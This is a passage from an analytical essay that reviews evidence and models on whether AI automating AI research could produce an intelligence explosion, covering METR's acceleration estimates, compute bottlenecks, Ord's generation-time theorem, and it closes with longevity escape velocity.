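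People still supply most of the important ideas. The researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. Some of those responsible for the same stage of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

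Outside accounts give a similar picture. In a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote at the end of November that AI now proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge the results. AISI's *Technical primer* adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

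Judgement may be less exclusive to humans than this suggests. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But these decisions are easier than deciding which project to pursue.

Adding more AI researchers may also bring less progress than the equation assumes. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but gained almost nothing more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents as quickly finding the easy improvements but being unable to find the harder ones. If that holds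 in general, λ is low for AI researchers, and 20 million copies would do the work of far fewer than 20 million people. But the evidence is one agent run on one small problem, and a better model might find harder improvements.

### How much faster is the research?

The best way to measure the effect of AI on research would be to give it to some researchers at random and not to others. METR did something close to this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating how much AI helps them.

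In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about four times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly.

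Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". This was weaker evidence against a doubling than it appeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The private version added, however, that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

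METR's larger investigation gives the best current evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, looking at data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that in October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

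| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, on its own version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Different ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

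The range across methods and the figure that includes other companies come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The case against that reading therefore depends on a few unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

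The acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training computation, wasn't the cause. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

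The most serious alternative explanation is a new technique, because one has caused an acceleration before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models first appeared in late 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily account for a further doubling after October 2025. A later technique might, but readers can't check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides significantly uncertain.

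The 80 per cent figure is therefore an informed judgement that outsiders have to take on trust. The doubled pace is better supported, but only on tasks with clear answers, and METR notes that its baseline may have been unusually slow. A speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times seems reasonable for Anthropic's models on such tasks.

Staff again reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence. If people really did 12 times as much research and measured progress was only 1.9 times as fast, the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort would be about 0.26. Either the staff are exaggerating, or extra research labour speeds up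 progress far less than the λ of 1.4 in Chan and colleagues' calculation implies, and both are likely true to some extent.

A doubled pace is also far from self-sustaining acceleration. The argument from software feedback holds computing power fixed, but Anthropic was using more of it than before. Its human researchers were still in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant. If AI doubled the pace of progress once and never raised it again, each later year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace, but no intelligence explosion.

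The acceleration could also be limited to the abilities that help to improve AI, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might get much better at writing fast code and raising test scores, and so speed up the next round of the same work, while its judgement in medicine or business improved at the old rate. This is the gap between Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity G and the capacity H that people care about. METR's estimate can't rule this out because it relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which mainly measures tasks that are easy to check.

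The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In August 2025, METR had asked forecasters whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines computation with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion, have since moved earlier, with AI that beats the top human experts now expected between September 2027 and September 2028. The forecasts moved mainly because of METR's finding, so the new dates aren't independent evidence for an explosion.

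METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind several times during the investigation. The next few models should be a better test than any forecast. If the feedback is as strong as the estimates of r suggest, the speed-up should keep rising well beyond twofold as AI takes over more of the research. If AI's share of the work keeps growing but the speed-up stays near twofold, either λ is low for AI researchers or something other than research labour is limiting progress.

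## Limits from computing power, data and tasks left to people

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with a process that can never run more than ten times faster because a tenth of it can't be sped up. The same reasoning applies to AI research. If AI made the other nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster, a 100-day job would take 10.9 days, 10 of them spent on the part that hadn't changed. The job would be about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.9 days.

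| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

### Tasks left to people

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises fastest often take up a shrinking share of spending because their products become so cheap. Growth then depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, which Charles Jones calls "weak links". Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than human clerks did, but the economy has grown far less than that because it needs many things besides arithmetic. But as Cunningham and colleagues note, the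 three economists also derived conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate or even explode.

In AI research, the main constraint may be judgement about which projects to pursue, which people still mostly supply. But the share of work that needs people will probably shrink as AI improves, and Tadepalli builds this into his model. The arithmetic above gives a rough idea of how fast it has to shrink for progress to accelerate. Suppose AI does its part almost instantly, so that halving the human part doubles the pace of research. If the returns to research, r, are 1.5, effective research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, each time technology doubles to keep the percentage growth rate steady. So progress accelerates as long as each doubling removes more than 37 per cent of the work that people still do. Chan and colleagues also think that hard-to-automate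 tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though they call the evidence indirect.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, each using half of its computing power. If AI cut one process's use to zero, the system's efficiency would double and then stall. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The researchers therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until AI has made the easy improvements. These are most likely in work that takes little computing power to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to speed up because testing the design means training it.

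### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, its progress would depend on whether extra thinking could substitute for extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher.

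When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but extra labour achieves less than it would if computing power grew with it. The usual formula, for any σ except 1, is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

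F is research effort, K is computing power, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. In the table, K stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Increase in effort with 1,000 times the labour | Increase with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
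| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no ceiling |

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort only about fivefold.

### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu start from the research equation and ask when growth would explode if computing power stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when λ exceeds β, the familiar condition. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

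Their data consist of 27 yearly records up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher, and they did. Each 1 per cent fall in the relative price went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing power per researcher, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

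Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Useful experiments may have to grow as those models do. Over the period, a single calculation became cheaper, but the price of an experiment of this size rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

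| Data | σ with computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 records | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Prices of computing power calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Being below 1 matters less than it seems, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still lets effort rise up to about 300 times its present level.

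Whitfill and Wu regard the question as unsettled. They have better data for the version with computing power, but if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and it changed it completely. Both versions also make the crude assumption that every company's computing power for research was a third of the amount it used for training, in every year. Companies rarely publish the research figure, so Whitfill and Wu based this ratio on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a constant, even though it is one of the two inputs whose substitution they are trying to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

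The ratio is also in doubt. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, later estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The first estimate suggests that computing power isn't a strict bottleneck and the second suggests that it is, but both are therefore too weak to settle the question.

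Scarce computing power could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where σ is exactly 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending, so extra labour alone has only a third of the effect. This reduces all their central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, to below 1. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right, and research effort grew no faster than he and Whitfill had assumed, the estimates of r roughly double, and a third of the highest is about 1.3.

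### Gains that depend on scale

Computing power could also limit progress because some algorithms bring large benefits only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer design, made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient.

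They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If that trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, switching to the transformer made those runs about 350 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

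This evidence suggests that much of what looked like steady progress from many discoveries came from applying two of them in ever larger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, that source of progress would end, and similar discoveries would be harder to make. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing power to find and test.

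However, the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ho points out that the conclusion extends the trend to a scale about 100,000 times larger than that of the experiments. He also notes that models kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training runs hadn't grown much, so scale can't easily explain the improvement.

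Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. AI systems trying to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### Progress in data

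Better data may explain some of the remaining gains. Ho describes an argument by AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now spend billions of dollars on carefully filtered text, text written by other models, and practice tasks that computers can score. In an early example of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training computation.

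Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so it reduces the computing power needed for existing abilities without necessarily producing new ones. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Filtering web pages therefore can't account for most of a gain of thousands of times, though practice tasks and model-written text may have contributed a lot since then.

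Data could make an explosion harder or easier. Some data come from human experts, customers or physical experiments, and a larger AI workforce can't produce those just by thinking. But AI can write and check practice tasks in mathematics and programming, and Ho suggests that better training tasks alone might be enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering data to give a one-time boost, but they expect practice tasks to be easier to keep expanding. An explosion that depended on practice tasks would probably go furthest in fields where computers can check the answers.

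### Why computing power might bind late

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the argument about computing power. Davidson questions whether estimates of σ from other industries apply to AI research. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply it by thousands. Studies of longer periods also find higher values, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that if everyone in their field were as good as the best, progress would be about six times as fast.

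Davidson also lists ways to get more out of the same chips. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, stop the unpromising ones early and tune every part of the software. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

The last of these gains disappears if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest models, because better algorithms make those models more capable too. Small experiments can also be misleading. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

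Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it assumes that the measured progress came from research. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of it came from the growth of the training runs themselves, which makes the history weaker evidence that research can progress without large experiments.

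His best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, so computing power would limit progress only in the later stages of an explosion. This guess rests mainly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that unlimited AI labour could speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. But even for values of σ within his range, computing power matters fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if it is 0.83.

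Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will increase effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome about a 15 per cent chance. Such a gain would equal five to ten years of software progress at a rate of threefold to tenfold a year, so both men should put the chance of a smaller explosion higher than these figures.

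### What a ceiling rules out

With a given stock of chips and a given share of the work left to people, AI can speed up research only up to a ceiling. Under those conditions, the ceiling rules out growth to infinity, the kind of explosion that Whitfill and Wu's model describes, but it leaves room for a large speed-up. The ceiling can also rise as chips are added. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, and in the formula for research effort, tripling computing power triples the ceiling. Growth in computing capacity could slow, though. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition.

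Progress would slow once research reached the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow. Suppose the ceiling limits the initial speed-up to tenfold, and efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months. If β is 1, the next year brings about 4.3 doublings, or 19 months of progress at the old pace. If β is 0.43, it brings 7.4 doublings, or 33 months of progress, including two years' worth in the first six months. A tenfold ceiling therefore wouldn't allow ten years of progress in one year, but it would still allow an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition if the difficulty of finding ideas rose slowly enough.

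### An experiment to measure substitution

AI companies could measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, using AI labour to keep the cost down. In a simple version, one group of teams would keep its present resources, and three others would get 100 times the AI labour, 100 times the computing power, or both. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the extra labour alone should double research effort if σ is 0.5, raise it about sixfold if σ is 0.83, tenfold if σ is 1, and 35-fold if σ is 2.58. The other groups would show how much weight computing power has and how strongly progress responds when both inputs increase. To save money, all four groups could start with very small computing budgets.

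The company would then have to test the teams' best ideas in a full-sized training run, because a gain in small models can grow or vanish in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips for that. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But the programmers METR studied couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, so managers' guesses about resources they have never had may not be much better.

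## How the time needed for each round of improvement limits growth

Testing an idea in a full-sized training run takes months, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Ord thinks most models of an intelligence explosion overlook this kind of delay. He uses the term "generation time" for how long one full round of improvement takes, from a better AI to the even better AI it helps build. He argues that growth can't go to infinity unless the generation time shrinks toward zero.

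He illustrates this with a simplified version of a model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In this version, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. As in Chalmers's argument from speed, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which the AI systems work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

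Now suppose that every round must take at least three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the chips. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years from the start | Doubling every two years | Shrinking rounds, three-month floor | Shrinking rounds, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | infinite |
| 5 | 5.7 | 512 | – |
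| 6 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

With the floor, speed never becomes infinite, but from the fourth year on it doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase. Four doublings would have taken eight years at the original pace, so this is still an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. A floor of one year would only double the original pace, while a floor of one week would multiply it by about 100.

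Solomonoff's own equations also include money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when only people worked on it, and would fall faster in proportion to the combined number of human and AI computer scientists. If each year's budget is enough to buy AI equal to a tenth of the human computer scientists at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, they take more than 21 years. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but he still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

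### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the amount by which it raises capability. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

In words, the times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages. The gains must also add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

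If the times needed for the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't pass that total even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

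The length of each round can shrink toward zero without meeting the Zeno condition. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on do meet the condition, because all of them together take less than 20 months.

If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, larger gains per round can't make capability infinite in a finite time. Ord gives an extreme example in which round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In his contrasting example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Capability then reaches infinity shortly after year 100, although A is only about 70 at year 50.

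### Why the usual equation hides the delay

In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, each gain immediately helps produce the next one, like interest that compounds continuously. In the earlier example with p = 2, capability becomes infinite at year 10. If the gains feed back only once a year, capability is about 6 at year 10, about 16,000 at year 15 and over 26 million at year 16. Capability then keeps accelerating forever but is finite at every date.

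In the continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time is a rare special case. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that growth is exponential if computers produce knowledge and computing power grows in proportion to that knowledge. If computing power grows with the square of knowledge, because each computer gets faster and there are also more of them, growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found an equation between the two, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives a double exponential. Squaring the term in brackets makes growth singular again.

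If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone using the standard equation would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that this pattern, if it continued, would give growth of roughly e^(0.05t²) after t months, which is always finite.

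An elasticity above 1, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use for self-sustaining acceleration, therefore doesn't show that growth is singular. No measurement over a limited period can show that, because the theorem's conditions concern every future round. Doubling times can't be used in place of generation times either, because in the example with yearly feedback, the doubling time shrinks toward zero while each round still takes a year.

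### How short could the rounds get?

Ord estimates that an AI system can already complete a round of improvement in seconds when it changes only its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades, and designing a new chip for existing machines falls somewhere in between.

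The shortest rounds probably can't sustain an explosion on their own. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same. AI could also make training faster, as Eth and Davidson suggested, so that each generation took less time to produce than the one before. But they didn't claim this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects each kind of round to reach some minimum length.

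Adding researchers doesn't remove that minimum. Phil Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, makes a related argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published in July, shortly before Ord's paper. Trammell's example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Training runs face the same constraint because many calculations must wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can do more runs at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each run.

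Trammell concludes that the outcome depends on how quickly technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If that number keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the usual models hold. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags far enough, growth speeds up but settles at a steady percentage rate. He still thinks an explosion is probable, and that the switch from human to machine research could itself cause a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work at once.

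### From acceleration to a plateau

In a scenario Ord finds plausible, progress starts exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The machine-speed exponential requires every round to multiply capability by the same factor, which the theorem doesn't establish. Growth would be linear if each round added a fixed amount, and the growth rate would keep rising if the factor kept rising, even with rounds of minimum length, as in the example with yearly feedback. The software feedback model implies a rising factor when the returns to research, r, are above 1, because each generation brings a larger workforce to the next round. Trammell's argument gives a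 reason to doubt this, since a company may not be able to use millions more researchers within a three-month round. Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Ord's paper yet, and the assumption of a constant factor seems the best one to challenge.

Ord lists several ceilings at which capability might level off:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't win a hopeless game or predict every chaotic system.
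- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
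- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

An explosion could therefore end well short of an all-knowing machine, and two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels. Physical limits are probably too distant to matter at first. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that the volume of space anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. This limit would eventually end exponential growth in the use of resources, but it would not prevent a few years of very fast progress on Earth.

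### A model with a half-year delay

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a delay directly into a differential equation. His September paper asks whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle or a smaller one. The answer depends on a ratio:

R = χa / h

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes h as σ, the letter used earlier for the elasticity of substitution.) Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If AI does all the research and capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, R is the same as r.

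Because each round of improvement takes time, a small gain can grow at most R-fold per cycle, even with unlimited research effort. With half-year cycles and an R of 1.5, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

Burtsev simulated how long it would take to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning broad competence across important tasks, to superintelligence, meaning much better performance on the same tasks. All the runs with feedback use a half-year delay. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

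| Strength of feedback, a | Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, the last stretch takes less time than a single feedback cycle because it benefits from improvements made before AGI. So the transition can take less than six months even with a six-month delay. Progress also speeds up in the second row, where R never exceeds 1, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

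These dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fit expert surveys and had no direct measurements of a, χ or h. The two thresholds are also arbitrary points on a scale with a fixed upper limit. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, fall between the peaks in the third and fourth rows, but the comparison is rough because R changes during each run. The simulations do show that, with a realistic delay, the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

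### How much the delay changes the forecasts

Ord's theorem makes a literal infinity even less credible, but few people expected one. In a 2009 survey of the field, Sandberg could name only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of infinite information in a collapsing universe.

The theorem helps show where the usual equations may break down. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Efficiency would then double every two weeks, but a company needs much longer than that to train a new model.

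Suppose instead that the AI workforce improves only when a new model arrives, every three months, and works at a constant level in between. With the same figures, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about three years and never becomes infinitely fast. The third year still brings more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If new models arrive every six months, reaching the tenfold pace takes five years or more. With the more cautious λ of 0.6 and three-month rounds, it takes between four and five years, compared with about three in the continuous model.

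These results are not in either paper, and they probably exaggerate the delay because companies can improve scaffolds and run existing models more efficiently without waiting for the next model. But the results suggest that generation time could easily add years to a forecast, even if it doesn't prevent an explosion. Ord proposes that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would make this effect much easier to estimate.

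In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. His paper supports a narrower conclusion, and he warns in it that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. To rule out years of progress in months, a sceptic would have to show that rounds of improvement can't become much shorter or bring much larger gains than they do now. Any minimum generation time above zero would stop progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the minimum would have to be close to the current generation time to keep progress near its present pace.

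## Radical life extension

In medicine, one round of improvement can take decades, because nobody can confirm that a treatment gives people 20 extra years until people have lived those years. There are nevertheless two linked arguments that some people alive today could live for centuries. The first is that a treatment only has to keep people alive until a better one arrives, not defeat ageing. The second is that advanced AI will produce the better treatments in time.

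### Longevity escape velocity

In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) set out the argument that early treatments could keep people alive until better ones arrive. He proposed seven kinds of therapy to repair the damage that ageing leaves in cells and tissues, not just slow its build-up. He reasoned that people already live so long that a 30 per cent increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients another 20 years. Researchers could use those years to develop a second generation of therapies that added another 30 per cent, and so on. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey (2007) put the starting point at therapies that give middle-aged people 30 more years of youthful life.

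The condition for this to work is a sum. Let R be a person's remaining life expectancy today, g the years that medicine adds to it in a given year, and a the years that ageing takes away. After n years, the person's remaining life expectancy is:

R + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) − (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds to people's remaining life expectancy at least as fast as ageing reduces it. The gains don't have to keep up every year, since a single gain of 20 years could cover a long period without progress.

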